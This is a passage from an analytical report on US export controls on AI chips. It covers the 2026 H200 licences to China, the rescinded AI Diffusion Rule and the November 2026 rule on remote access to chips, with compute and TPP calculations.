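Former officials have also objected to trading national security decisions for revenue. The payment gives the government a financial reason to approve licences, and it has no bearing on whether a chip will help the Chinese military. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, and 25% of that would be $600 million. That is a small amount for the federal government, but the government receives it only if BIS approves the sales.

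A defender could answer that the companies profit from a privilege the government grants, so the public should have a share. That may be fair as tax policy, but a 25 per cent charge makes American chips more expensive compared with Huawei's. This is hard to reconcile with the main argument for the sales, that Chinese companies should come to depend on American technology.

### Approved chips and delivered chips

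On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released BIS's licensing records for December 2025 to May 2026. Companies had asked to send 3.4 million chips to China. BIS approved 879,868 of them, about 26 per cent, as Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026) reports.

The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) lists 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The Pentagon has named all four as companies with links to the Chinese military, and their 272,000 chips are 31 per cent of the total. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called that share "astonishing" and questioned whether the Commerce Department had seriously reviewed the risks, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*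 (2026). Commerce replied that the January rule had added significant security requirements.

Tencent's allocation is large even by the standards of frontier training, since 150,000 of these chips running at peak speed could perform 10^26 operations in about a week. California imposes safety duties on developers at that level of training compute, but BIS approved the chips for a Chinese company under a rule with no comparable duty. The two rules have different purposes, and nobody was required to compare them before BIS issued the licences.

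None of the approved chips had reached China by 11 May. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Mast's committee that shipments had begun but were very few. An American licence was not enough for a buyer, because Beijing was also restricting imports of the H200 to reduce China's dependence on the United States. Nvidia acknowledged those restrictions in a filing to investors in August.

The reported stockpile of H200s in Hong Kong is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. Republic World carries Reuters reports that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, and that around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval. If Nvidia had counted the 600,000 in its $2.4 billion of quarterly sales, it would have received at most $4,000 for each, far below the price of an H200. Either Nvidia had not recorded most of them as sales in that quarter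 or the stockpile estimate is wrong.

On 17 November, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. Colette Kress, who was interim chief executive between Huang's resignation and reinstatement that month, gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent. BIS had issued its rule on remote access to chips the day before, and Congress was pressing for tighter controls.

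For most of 2026, how many H200s reached China depended at least as much on Beijing and Nvidia as on the limits BIS had set. The low number of deliveries is poor evidence that the January rule's conditions were strict, because Chinese officials were holding back chips that BIS had already approved.

### Effects on Chinese developers and chip makers

Supporters argue that the controls have kept Chinese developers short of compute. In an April 2026 statement published by the House Intelligence Committee (2026), its chairman and Mast said that the controls had strengthened America's advantage. They had just attended a classified briefing, so outsiders can't examine the evidence. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) reports that lawmakers and expert witnesses at a hearing that January agreed that China wasn't about to overtake the United States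 in AI, but warned that more American chips could speed China's progress.

Published figures also suggest that Chinese chip production fell short of demand. In a July 2025 letter, Moolenaar expected Huawei's manufacturer to make about 200,000 Ascend 910B processors that year, while American companies planned to deploy more than 14 million AI processors. The first figure is based on the assumption that production hadn't grown since 2024, and the second may include much weaker chips, so the 70-fold gap is a rough guide at best. The requests for 3.4 million chips are stronger evidence. Some may have been speculative, but sellers probably wouldn't have sought licences for so many if Chinese factories were meeting demand.

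A shortage of chips doesn't show how far the controls have delayed Chinese models. Chinese developers have improved their algorithms, and some may have distilled American models, so their models may not lag in proportion to their chip shortage. To estimate the delay, researchers would have to know what those developers would have built with free access to Nvidia's products, which no one has observed.

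Huang thinks the controls help China in the long run. In testimony to Congress in December 2026, he argued that a ban on all chip sales would push China to build up its own industry and give Huawei an opening (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*, 2026). He accepts that national security should set some boundaries. Nvidia would earn a great deal from the sales, which is a reason to examine his argument carefully but not to dismiss it.

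Dario Amodei, who leads the AI company Anthropic, disagrees. He wrote in January 2026 that China is determined to develop its own chips "one way or another", and that American sales only give it a boost during the years this will take. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so he has an interest in the outcome too.

Beijing's conduct in 2026 supports Amodei on this point. Huang's strategy works only if China accepts dependence on American chips, and the Chinese government turned many of them away when it had the chance to buy. China was already pursuing self-reliance before the controls, so they can't be the only cause of Huawei's growth. The controls may still have accelerated that growth by leading private Chinese companies to buy domestic chips they would otherwise have avoided.

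The effects of the chip limits are also hard to separate from those of the controls on chip-making equipment, some of which BIS introduced in the same 2022 rule. If Huawei can't make enough chips, that is probably in large part because its manufacturer lacks advanced machines. A government could in principle sell China more chips and still restrict the machines, or do the reverse, but the record since 2022 provides little evidence of how either policy would work alone.

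Some restricted chips have contributed to Chinese models anyway. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes research that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models, which suggest that developers trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. These chips are a generation newer than the H200, and the United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell them to China. The finding is consistent with earlier claims by American officials. But the patterns can't show whether developers used smuggled chips or rented chips abroad, which was apparently lawful at the time.

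Smuggling was a main subject of Huang's testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Ten days earlier, according to Lau and colleagues, the Commerce Department had added seven Southeast Asian companies to its list of restricted businesses, including Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and large Nvidia customer. There is no reliable public count of the restricted chips that have reached Chinese developers, but even a modest number could matter if a few leading companies received most of them.

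The evidence makes it likely that the controls have reduced the compute available in China. The evidence is much weaker on how many months this has delayed Chinese developers, and on whether it will still slow them once domestic chip production has grown.

### Adaptation or incoherence

The sequence looks rather different when the TPP of each chip stands beside the decision about it.

| Date | Limit or decision | Chip and its TPP | Time until next change |
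|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licence at 4,800 with links of 600 GB/s | A800, about 5,000; H800, about 16,000 | 12 months |
| October 2023 | TPP and performance density | H20, 2,368 | 18 months |
| April 2025 | Licence for the H20 | H20, 2,368 | 3 months |
| July 2025 | H20 sales resume | H20, 2,368 | 5 months |
| December 2025 | H200 sales announced | H200, about 16,000 | 5 weeks |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review below 21,000 and 6,500 GB/s of memory bandwidth | H200, about 16,000; MI325X, about 20,900 | 10 months, to the remote access rule |

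In a statement from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), Kessler defended the last of these rules by saying that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology". This argument has some merit. BIS found and corrected the fault in its first limit within about a year, which no legislature in the previous cases has managed. It later began to measure memory as well. A fixed TPP limit would eventually cover chips that China could make itself, and would then cost American companies sales without denying China anything.

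*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the path since 2022 as uneven but moving towards wider controls. That is fair if it includes the controls on equipment and remote access, but the limits on direct chip sales to China were both tightened and loosened.

The case that the controls are incoherent rests mainly on the nine months from April 2025. The government was blocking a chip with a TPP of 2,368 at the start of that period, but by the end BIS was willing to consider chips with almost nine times that TPP. No published estimate suggests that Chinese chip-making improved nearly as much over the same months.

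Progress at the American frontier doesn't explain the change either, because a limit that kept the same distance from the frontier would still have covered the H200. When BIS set its first limit in 2022, Nvidia was replacing the A100 with the H100, and the limit covered both chips. In December 2025 the H200 was likewise the predecessor of Nvidia's leading chips, but the government allowed its export to China. The government had become willing to let China come closer to the frontier.

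A government may have good reasons to change its export controls, and a trade agreement could be worth some loss of advantage. But a company deciding what to design, or an ally deciding whether to adopt matching controls, needs to know whether the next change will depend on Chinese chip-making, American chip-making or the next summit. Anyone who had read the 2022 rule and looked at the A800 could have predicted the 2023 fix, but no technical fact would have let them predict the reversals of 2025.

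The January 2026 limits include no formula or date for revising them, so the same argument is likely to return. By November the H200 was two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. As the permitted chips fall further behind, they will become less useful to Chinese buyers, and Nvidia will have more reason to ask for a higher limit.

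In 2025, Moolenaar proposed replacing the fixed number with a standard that stays just ahead of the best chip China can make in quantity. American companies could then compete with Huawei for ordinary sales, and their chips would add little to what Chinese developers could already buy at home. The standard would also give the limit a stated purpose, which the successive TPP figures have lacked.

BIS would have to estimate Chinese production, and the dispute over Huawei in December 2025 shows how hard that is. If BIS had counted the chip that Moolenaar says Huawei obtained illegally, evading the controls would have raised the limit for everyone. Huawei could exaggerate its output to win Chinese customers access to better American chips, or understate it to keep American competitors out.

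A standard for individual chips also doesn't limit quantity. Moolenaar (2025) objected to the H200 decision because China might get "potentially millions of chips", and argued that total computing power matters more than the efficiency of each chip. By that reasoning, BIS would need to limit the aggregate TPP going to China as well as the TPP of a single chip. The January rule takes a crude step in that direction by capping units.

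## The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing framework that was never enforced

A week before President Biden left office, BIS issued a single set of worldwide licensing rules for advanced chips and AI models, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. No company had to follow the requirements, so nobody knows how well they would have worked. The rule is still the fullest American attempt at a single compute regime.

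### Three groups of countries

Earlier controls had kept advanced chips mainly from China and other countries of concern. The Diffusion Rule required a licence to send them anywhere outside the United States. It covered chips in the strictest tier of the October 2023 limits, which begins at a TPP of 4,800 for most chips. Exceptions depended on where the buyer was located and where its parent company was headquartered.

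Companies in eighteen close allies, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, could buy chips without a licence after certifying that they wouldn't pass them to restricted users. Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia, stayed under the existing strict controls. BIS limited how many chips the remaining countries could buy. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* counts about 120 countries in this group. Ten European Union members were on the list of allies, but others, such as Poland and Portugal, were not.

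BIS had previously worried that the Chinese military could use even a few advanced chips. It now also wanted to keep the largest clusters where chips were unlikely to be diverted. Press reports had already identified Chinese companies that bought controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries.

### How a Polish company would have bought chips

BIS set its quantity limits in aggregate TPP. The table converts them into Nvidia H100s at about 16,000 TPP each. TecEx, a shipping company, gives the same equivalents for the national limit and the final company limit.

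| Limit in a middle-group country | Aggregate TPP | H100s, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer, each year, without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Whole country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| One validated company, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| One validated company, early 2026 | 1.9 billion | 120,000 |
| One validated company, 2027 | 5.1 billion | 320,000 |

A Polish company could have bought 1,000 H100s, or 16 million TPP, under the exception for small orders if it bought directly from an exporter and certified that it was within its yearly limit. The exporter would have had to notify BIS before the shipment, because it exceeded 3.2 million TPP, and send BIS the certificate within 30 days of the export. Even a buyer that used its full yearly limit of about 1,700 H100s would have posed little threat at the frontier, since that many chips running at peak speed need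 nearly two years to perform 10^26 operations.

The exporter would have needed a licence for 10,000 H100s. Its application would have included a purchase order and the chips' total TPP, and the order would have used a fifth of Poland's national allocation. BIS would have presumed approval while enough of the allocation remained and refused applications once it ran out, so the exporter's chances would have depended partly on what other Polish buyers had already ordered. The Polish government could have obtained up to twice the allocation by giving Washington security assurances.

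An order for 200,000 H100s would have been four times the size of the national allocation. The company could have placed it only as a "validated end user", a data-centre operator that BIS had approved in advance. It would have had to:

- have a credible plan or a record of good physical, cyber and personnel security;
- have no ties to the militaries of embargoed countries;
- remove any dependence on advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment;
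- report its chip inventory and customers twice a year, and open its records to inspection;
- explain how it would verify that the chips were still in Poland, for example by timing signals to nearby secure servers.

A validated company had its own allocation in each country where BIS approved it, and its purchases didn't count against the country's allocation. From the third quarter of 2026, the Polish company's allocation would have been large enough for all 200,000 chips.

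American and allied cloud companies could apply for a broader approval to build data centres in most of the world. They could place no more than a quarter of their computing power outside the United States and the allied countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-group country. American companies had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. An American company with a million H100s could have put at most 70,000 in Poland.

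These reports and inspections would have given BIS much better evidence than the figures developers report under the training thresholds. BIS would still have relied on companies' own inventories for much of its information, and it would have needed enough staff to check them.

### The control on model weights

The rule also introduced the first US export controls on model weights. It required a licence to export the weights of a closed model (one whose weights are unpublished) if training had taken at least 10^26 operations. BIS reasoned that a thief can copy weights in moments, and that anyone who holds them can more easily remove a model's safeguards.

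Companies headquartered in the United States or an allied country could have kept such weights in most of the world without a licence if they met security conditions. BIS would have applied a presumption of refusal to licence applications from companies headquartered elsewhere. The Polish company could still have used the model over the internet, because the rule placed no new limits on such access.

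The control also applied to models trained abroad on chips subject to US export rules. An Indian developer that trained a closed model above the threshold on Nvidia chips would have needed US permission to send the model's weights to another country.

BIS used the same threshold to restrict rented compute. Allied companies that bought chips without a licence had to promise not to rent them to companies headquartered outside the allied group for training a model covered by the weight control. BIS had connected limits on hardware, training and cloud services in one rule.

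The hardware and training limits weren't fully consistent, because BIS would have let Poland buy enough chips to train a model whose weights it considered too sensitive to send to a Polish company. A single cluster using Poland's whole national allocation could have performed 10^26 operations in about 23 days at peak speed, or two months at 40 per cent of peak.

The rule exempted open models. In January 2025 BIS knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged that the benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks for the time being. But the exemption would also have applied to larger open models in future, so a developer could have published weights for anyone to download even if it couldn't have sent them privately to a customer in Warsaw.

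### Limits that moved without an amendment

Under the rule, the allocation for validated companies would have risen every quarter, growing eightfold in two years, or about 2.8-fold a year. BIS based this schedule on its forecast of the clusters needed to train the most advanced models, and meant to keep these companies about 12 months behind the frontier.

This schedule partly accounted for growth at the frontier (*g*). If the largest clusters had grown fivefold a year, like the largest training runs, they would have been 25 times as big after those two years, and the companies would have been about 20 months behind instead of 12. Developers can also enlarge a training run by making it last longer, so clusters may grow more slowly than *g* and the gap may have widened less. BIS set no increases within 2027, so the gap would have widened faster that year.

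Measuring allocations in TPP also accounted for faster chips, since a chip twice as fast uses up twice as much of an allocation. A limit on the number of chips would have allowed more computing power with each new generation.

The national allocation, by contrast, was fixed until the end of 2027. BIS promised to review the figures for later years annually, together with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense. Over three years at a *g* of 5, a country at its limit would have fallen behind the largest training runs by a factor of 125. If *a* is 3, better algorithms would also have let it use the same chips to train models that had once needed 27 times as much compute. The allocation would have become too small for a country trying to keep up with the frontier and too large for an agency trying to contain a particular capability. The company schedule didn't adjust for better algorithms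 either.

For the weight control, BIS exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best open model on widely used benchmarks, because it saw little point in guarding weights when anyone could download a better model. The control therefore began at 10^26 operations or the number needed to match that open model, whichever was larger.

If matching the best open model took 4 × 10^26 operations, the control would have begun there and exempted a closed model trained with 3 × 10^26. If nobody then released a better open model for a year and *a* was 3, *N* would have fallen to about 1.3 × 10^26, and the control would have covered the closed model. No threshold in the American or European safety laws moves with algorithmic progress in this way.

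But the rule didn't specify whose training methods to use when calculating *N*. BIS noted that closed developers had private methods that achieved more with the same compute, so *N* would have depended on whether one used their methods or those of open developers. The same measurement problem led Heim and Koessler to advise against effective compute. BIS let companies classify their own models or rely on an opinion from the government's AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy.

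The control also couldn't apply to models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. With *a* at 3, matching the capability of a 10^26 model from January 2025 would have taken only about 1.1 × 10^25 operations two years later, well below that threshold. A small model distilled from a larger one, or one that relied on heavy inference, could also have been exempt. And because the exemption counted open models from every country, a Chinese developer could have loosened the American control by publishing a strong enough model.

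### Objections and replies

Among AI companies, Nvidia was the most notable opponent of the rule, according to Kharon, a risk-analysis firm. In its May 2025 statement, BIS adopted the industry's main criticisms, arguing that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by reducing them to "second-tier status". Morrison Foerster also reports protests from American allies and partners. BABL AI's *Commerce Department Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule, Tightens Global Chip Export Controls* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, called the previous administration's AI policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive".

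The rule as issued already addressed some of the complaint about burdens. It exempted small orders, most sales to allies, and chips that companies abroad were only manufacturing or storing. BIS expected it to add only about 800 submissions to the agency's paperwork. That figure doesn't include the cost of meeting the security conditions or the sales companies would lose once a country had used up its allocation, which probably mattered more to Nvidia.

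The diplomatic objection is harder to answer. BIS had two criteria for the allied group. A country needed measures to prevent chips being diverted, which its government could at least work towards. It also needed a business environment that would encourage companies to use AI in ways that served shared security interests, and a government could hardly know when it had met this second criterion. Governments in the middle group could negotiate for a larger allocation, but only up to double. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), a copy of the regulations checked that July, shows that the list of countries with a larger allocation was still empty. Governments had only four months to negotiate before the administration abandoned the rule, so the empty list is weak evidence that the offer was unattractive.

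Defenders could also reply that a rule limited to risky countries lets companies divert chips through other countries. BIS argued that a worldwide licence would let it see who was buying chips and where, and that slowing the spread of the largest clusters would give developers time to find and reduce the risks of each generation of models. The events of 2026 seem to strengthen the case for monitoring sales worldwide, but that case doesn't by itself justify capping sales to Poland.

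BIS issued the rule without a prior comment period, as US export law allows, and delayed compliance so that companies could prepare and respond. BIS (2025) counted 67 public comments by 16 May. The administration announced its decision two days before the comment period closed, so the comments can't have been the main reason for it.

### Eighteen months between suspension and repeal

In May 2025, Kessler told enforcement staff not to enforce the rule, and BIS promised to formally rescind and replace it later. So the rule's text stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when BIS removed most of it in its rule on remote access to chips.

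This arrangement caused trouble because the Diffusion Rule had absorbed part of an older control. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company headquartered in China or another embargoed country, even if the chips were going to a subsidiary in a country such as Malaysia. In January 2025 BIS moved this requirement for the strongest chips into the section containing the new worldwide licence, but left the requirement for weaker chips where it was. After BIS suspended the Diffusion Rule, some exporters could conclude that they no longer needed a licence to sell the strongest chips to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary, although they still needed one for weaker chips.

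An anonymous memo entitled "The floodgates have quietly opened" made that case in Washington on 29 May 2026, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Two days later, BIS responded in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the licence requirement for Chinese subsidiaries had applied all along. BIS said that the promise not to enforce covered only the Diffusion Rule's new requirements, and that the subsidiary requirement dated from 2023.

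The 2025 statement supports both readings. It identified the rule's "new compliance requirements" as the burden, which fits BIS's later account. But it also said that Kessler had told staff not to enforce the Diffusion Rule, without making an exception for the older control inside it. That control had never lapsed, because the section BIS had moved it to was still in the regulations. The dispute was about whether BIS had led exporters to believe it wouldn't enforce the control.

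Lawyers generally accepted BIS's reading of the law. Liu (2026), in *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, reported that they saw the document as more a clarification than a new restriction, though Beijing criticised it. National Law Review's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* agreed that the 2023 requirement had stayed in force but said companies might have broken it inadvertently because of the confusion. Good faith might not protect them. Hogan Lovells' *BIS’s new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* warned that BIS could pursue violations on a strict-liability basis, without proving that the exporter knew it was breaking the rule.

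Administration officials disagreed too. According to Tech Times, Bloomberg reported in early June that they had spent the week arguing over whether their policy had opened a gap. Exporters had some excuse for being unsure when even officials with access to the internal record couldn't agree.

The number of chips involved is very uncertain, and no public count settles it. Chris McGuire, the former official who later criticised the H200 approvals, said Chinese companies had been buying Nvidia's Blackwell chips "very likely at scale", and one unnamed industry source estimated hundreds of thousands of chips, according to NewsX's *Why US Suddenly Blocked Nvidia AI Chips From Reaching Chinese Firms Worldwide* (2026). Nvidia said the guidance changed nothing for it because a formal letter from the Commerce Department already required it to get a licence, according to Head Topics' *U.S. Commerce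 Department Moves to Close AI Chip Export Loophole to China*. If so, any large sales of its chips probably went through distributors or server makers that had received no such letter.

BIS allowed existing data centres to keep using and servicing their chips until further notice. On 17 June it confirmed in *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that the licence requirement also covered servers and other products containing the chips.

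### Why the rule failed

The rule was easy to abandon because BIS issued it a week before a change of president and set the main compliance date almost four months after the change. The new administration could therefore stop the rule before any company had organised its business around it. A statute would have survived longer. A rule issued earlier might have too, because companies that had already paid for security measures would have had some reason to defend it.

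But the October 2023 chip limits were just as easy to withdraw, and the Trump administration kept them in force even while it made exceptions for particular chips. It treated the Diffusion Rule differently mainly because of what the rule contained. The 2023 limits targeted China and other countries of concern. The administration attacked the Diffusion Rule's new allocations, which limited sales to friendly countries and restricted where American cloud companies could build.

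BIS's choices in November 2026 also show that the control on model weights was not lost simply because it had been in the same document as the allocations. By then, BIS could have kept any part of the rule it wanted. According to Morrison Foerster, it kept the exception for manufacturing and the worldwide reach of US rules over foreign-made chips. It removed the worldwide licence, the weight control and the approval system for data centres, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) set out.

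Combining so many measures gave the rule more opponents. Chip makers, cloud companies and dozens of governments had reasons to object to it, whereas a separate control on model weights would have given Nvidia little reason to object. BIS might have saved some provisions by issuing them separately and earlier, but nothing in the administration's later decisions suggests that it wanted the allocations in any form.

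Merging the rules did more to cause the confusion that followed. BIS moved a working control on Chinese subsidiaries into a contested new framework, so a decision about the framework could cast doubt on the control. BIS could have avoided this by leaving the 2023 requirement where it was and adding the worldwide licence beside it, or by providing that the old text would be restored if the new rule fell. The Trump administration could also have avoided it by naming in May 2025 the provisions it would still enforce.

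## The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

The November 2026 rule that removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule also changed how American export controls treat rented computing power. Until then the controls had applied to the chips themselves, so Chinese companies could apparently rent chips abroad that they couldn't buy.

This gap came from BIS's own reading of the law. In January 2009 it issued an advisory opinion that selling computing capacity over a network isn't an export, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The opinion mattered much more after the October 2022 chip limits. CSIS's *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls* gives the example of iFlytek, a Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia's A100 but could still rent A100s through third parties. Meanwhile, Malaysia,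 Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review. Smugglers probably took some of those chips to China, though renting them was simpler.

### Two earlier attempts to close the gap

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies and their foreign resellers verify the identity of foreign customers and report any whose rented computing could train a large AI model useful for cyberattacks. The government would have learned who was renting, but the proposal wouldn't have required a licence or covered a Singaporean company that rented out its own chips. Commerce doesn't appear to have finalised it.

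The Remote Access Security Act would go further by giving BIS power over foreign persons' use of controlled items through the internet or the cloud. The House passed it on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* reports that two Republican and two Democratic senators sponsor the Senate version, S. 3519. The bill had not become law by mid-November, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes before then, on its own or as part of another bill.

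The administration issued the rule without waiting for the Senate. In its announcement, BIS (2026) described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS didn't write. WilmerHale takes BIS's wording as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. The rule took effect on 19 November, with comments open until 19 January 2027, and BIS doesn't appear to have amended it by the start of December.

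### When a data centre needs a licence

Under the new section 744.24 of the export regulations, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will exceed the 12,000,000 TPP limit for covered companies. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Beijing company is therefore covered. BIS will review applications case by case and can allow a data centre to exceed the limit.

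The limit applies to the total capacity a data centre provides to covered companies, so three unrelated Chinese customers with 300 H100s each would together exceed it, although none would alone. BIS also adds up capacity across "linked data centers", which are separate sites that share work as a single pool. An operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a cluster between two buildings, even if the only connection between them is digital.

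A customer may have more success by splitting its business between operators. If a Chinese company rented 700 H100s from each of five unconnected operators, it would have 3,500 chips and no operator would be over the limit. To use them all for one training run, it would have to connect them, which might turn the sites into linked data centres without the operators knowing. It could run separate experiments or serve a chatbot without connecting them.

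The licence requirement continues after the sale. Suppose a Thai operator imports chips to serve local banks and later rents them above the limit to a Chinese company. The operator then needs BIS's permission, and would need it even if someone else had imported the chips. WilmerHale finds no exception for data centres that American companies run abroad.

The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, however, because their chips have not been exported. A Chinese company could rent computing power in Virginia that an operator in Malaysia would need a licence to provide. The 2024 proposal would at least have required the American provider to identify that customer.

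Data centres that were already providing "significant" computing power to covered companies have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. The rule doesn't define "significant", but A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) says it is reasonable to assume that anything above 12,000,000 TPP counts. Operators must have the licence by the deadline, not just have applied for it, and Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) lists what happens to those still without one among the rule's open questions. The comment period closes less than a month before the deadline, which leaves BIS little time to clarify this.

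The rule has one exception, for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content for users. Online shops and social media companies can keep renting chips for these systems without a licence if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. The system must do nothing else, and it can't generate text, images, audio, video or software. But a customer could also use the same chips to train a language model, so someone would have to monitor what the chips are running to know whether the exception still applied.

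### What the limit allows a company to train

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 757 of them fit within the limit. At 16 bits per operation, 12,000,000 TPP is a peak speed of 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17. Real training runs might achieve 40 per cent of that, or 3 × 10^17. Over 90 days, which is about 7.8 million seconds, the chips would perform

3 × 10^17 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

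DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the 6 × P × D formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The 757 chips could do that work in just over four months, or about five months based on DeepSeek's own figure of 2.8 million chip-hours. A Chinese company could therefore rent enough computing power for V3's final training run without anyone needing a licence, although it would need more for the experiments that come first. Training Meta's Llama 3 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, would take the same chips about four years.

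The table repeats the calculation for newer chips, using National Law Review's TPP figures. The last column assumes 16-bit training at 40 per cent of peak speed.

| Chip | TPP | Most chips within the limit | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 757 | 2.3 × 10^24 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 | 2.3 × 10^24 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 222 | 1.6 × 10^24 |

The number of chips allowed falls as chips get faster, so a new generation of hardware doesn't loosen the limit. For 16-bit training, the limit is tighter on the B300 than on the B200, because the B300's high TPP comes from its speed on 4-bit numbers. According to Nvidia's specifications, its 16-bit speed is the same as the B200's. Four of Nvidia's 72-chip B200 racks fit within the limit, but a fifth would exceed it.

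Better algorithms have the opposite effect. If *a* is 3, then after two years the 90-day allowance will be enough to do what takes about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP with today's methods. If *a* is 6, the figure is 8.4 × 10^25. Over the same two years, the largest training runs would grow 25-fold at a *g* of 5. The allowance would become more dangerous in absolute terms while falling further behind the frontier. BIS's stated purpose is to stop companies getting round the existing chip controls, which doesn't settle whether it should adjust the allowance for better algorithms or for larger training runs. BIS could change the allowance quickly by issuing another interim final rule, but the law firms describe no schedule or formula for doing so.

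The limit also measures inference capacity poorly. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but more and faster memory, so 757 H200s can serve a language model to more users than 757 H100s can. BIS included memory bandwidth in its January 2026 limits on sales to China but left it out of the rental limit.

The rule also does not limit how long a customer can keep the chips. A company that rented 757 H100s for a year could perform about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A limit on chip-hours would track total computation more directly, but a supplier would find it harder to apply before a sale because it would have to predict how long each customer would stay.

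### Checking the customer's customers

A chip supplier often has no contract with the people who use its chips. Under the rule, BIS therefore expects the supplier to obtain details of the data centre's customer checks and be ready to show them to the agency. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows a licence is required, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead.

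These checks must cover direct or indirect "ownership or control" by people or companies in the restricted countries. BIS wants to stop Chinese companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spin-offs. But the licence requirement depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. A Singaporean start-up with a small Chinese investor might not count as Chinese, yet the supplier would still have to find out about the investor. Holland & Knight thinks the phrase "ownership or control" implies a broad reading of "ultimate parent" that would consider control as well as ownership.

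The rule also counts computing power provided indirectly "for" a covered company. If an Indian developer rents chips abroad to train a model for a Chinese retailer, the supplier may need a licence even though the data centre has no Chinese customer. The preamble also mentions developers that provide models to Chinese companies, which, read literally, could include a developer with one Chinese client among hundreds. A supplier would have to ask about the data centre, its tenants and the tenants' clients, and each answer would depend on what the next company was willing to disclose.

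BIS added a second test by reinterpreting its 2023 control on chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. It now says the control has always covered chips for a data centre where a Chinese company uses more than half the computing power, even remotely. The two tests can give different results. A Chinese company renting 600 of a data centre's 1,000 H100s would be below the 12,000,000 limit but would fail the 50 per cent test. One renting 800 of 10,000 would pass the 50 per cent test but exceed the limit.

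### New licences for five countries and for chip designers

The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS considers chips more likely to be diverted from these countries than from most others. It will judge applications partly by how well each country enforces its export controls and cooperates with BIS. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

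Companies headquartered in the United States don't need this licence if their supplier sends BIS a monthly report. According to National Law Review (2026), the report must list the product, its TPP, the quantity, the destination, the parties to the sale and their ultimate parents. An American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor. BIS may find American companies easier to supervise, but the exemption also gives them a commercial advantage that doesn't depend on how carefully they check their customers.

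Chinese companies could also obtain computing power by designing their own chips and having a foreign foundry make them. Foundries already had to presume that certain advanced chips were controlled data-centre chips unless they could show otherwise. The rule removes two ways of rebutting that presumption when the designer is in a higher-risk country or has a parent company there.

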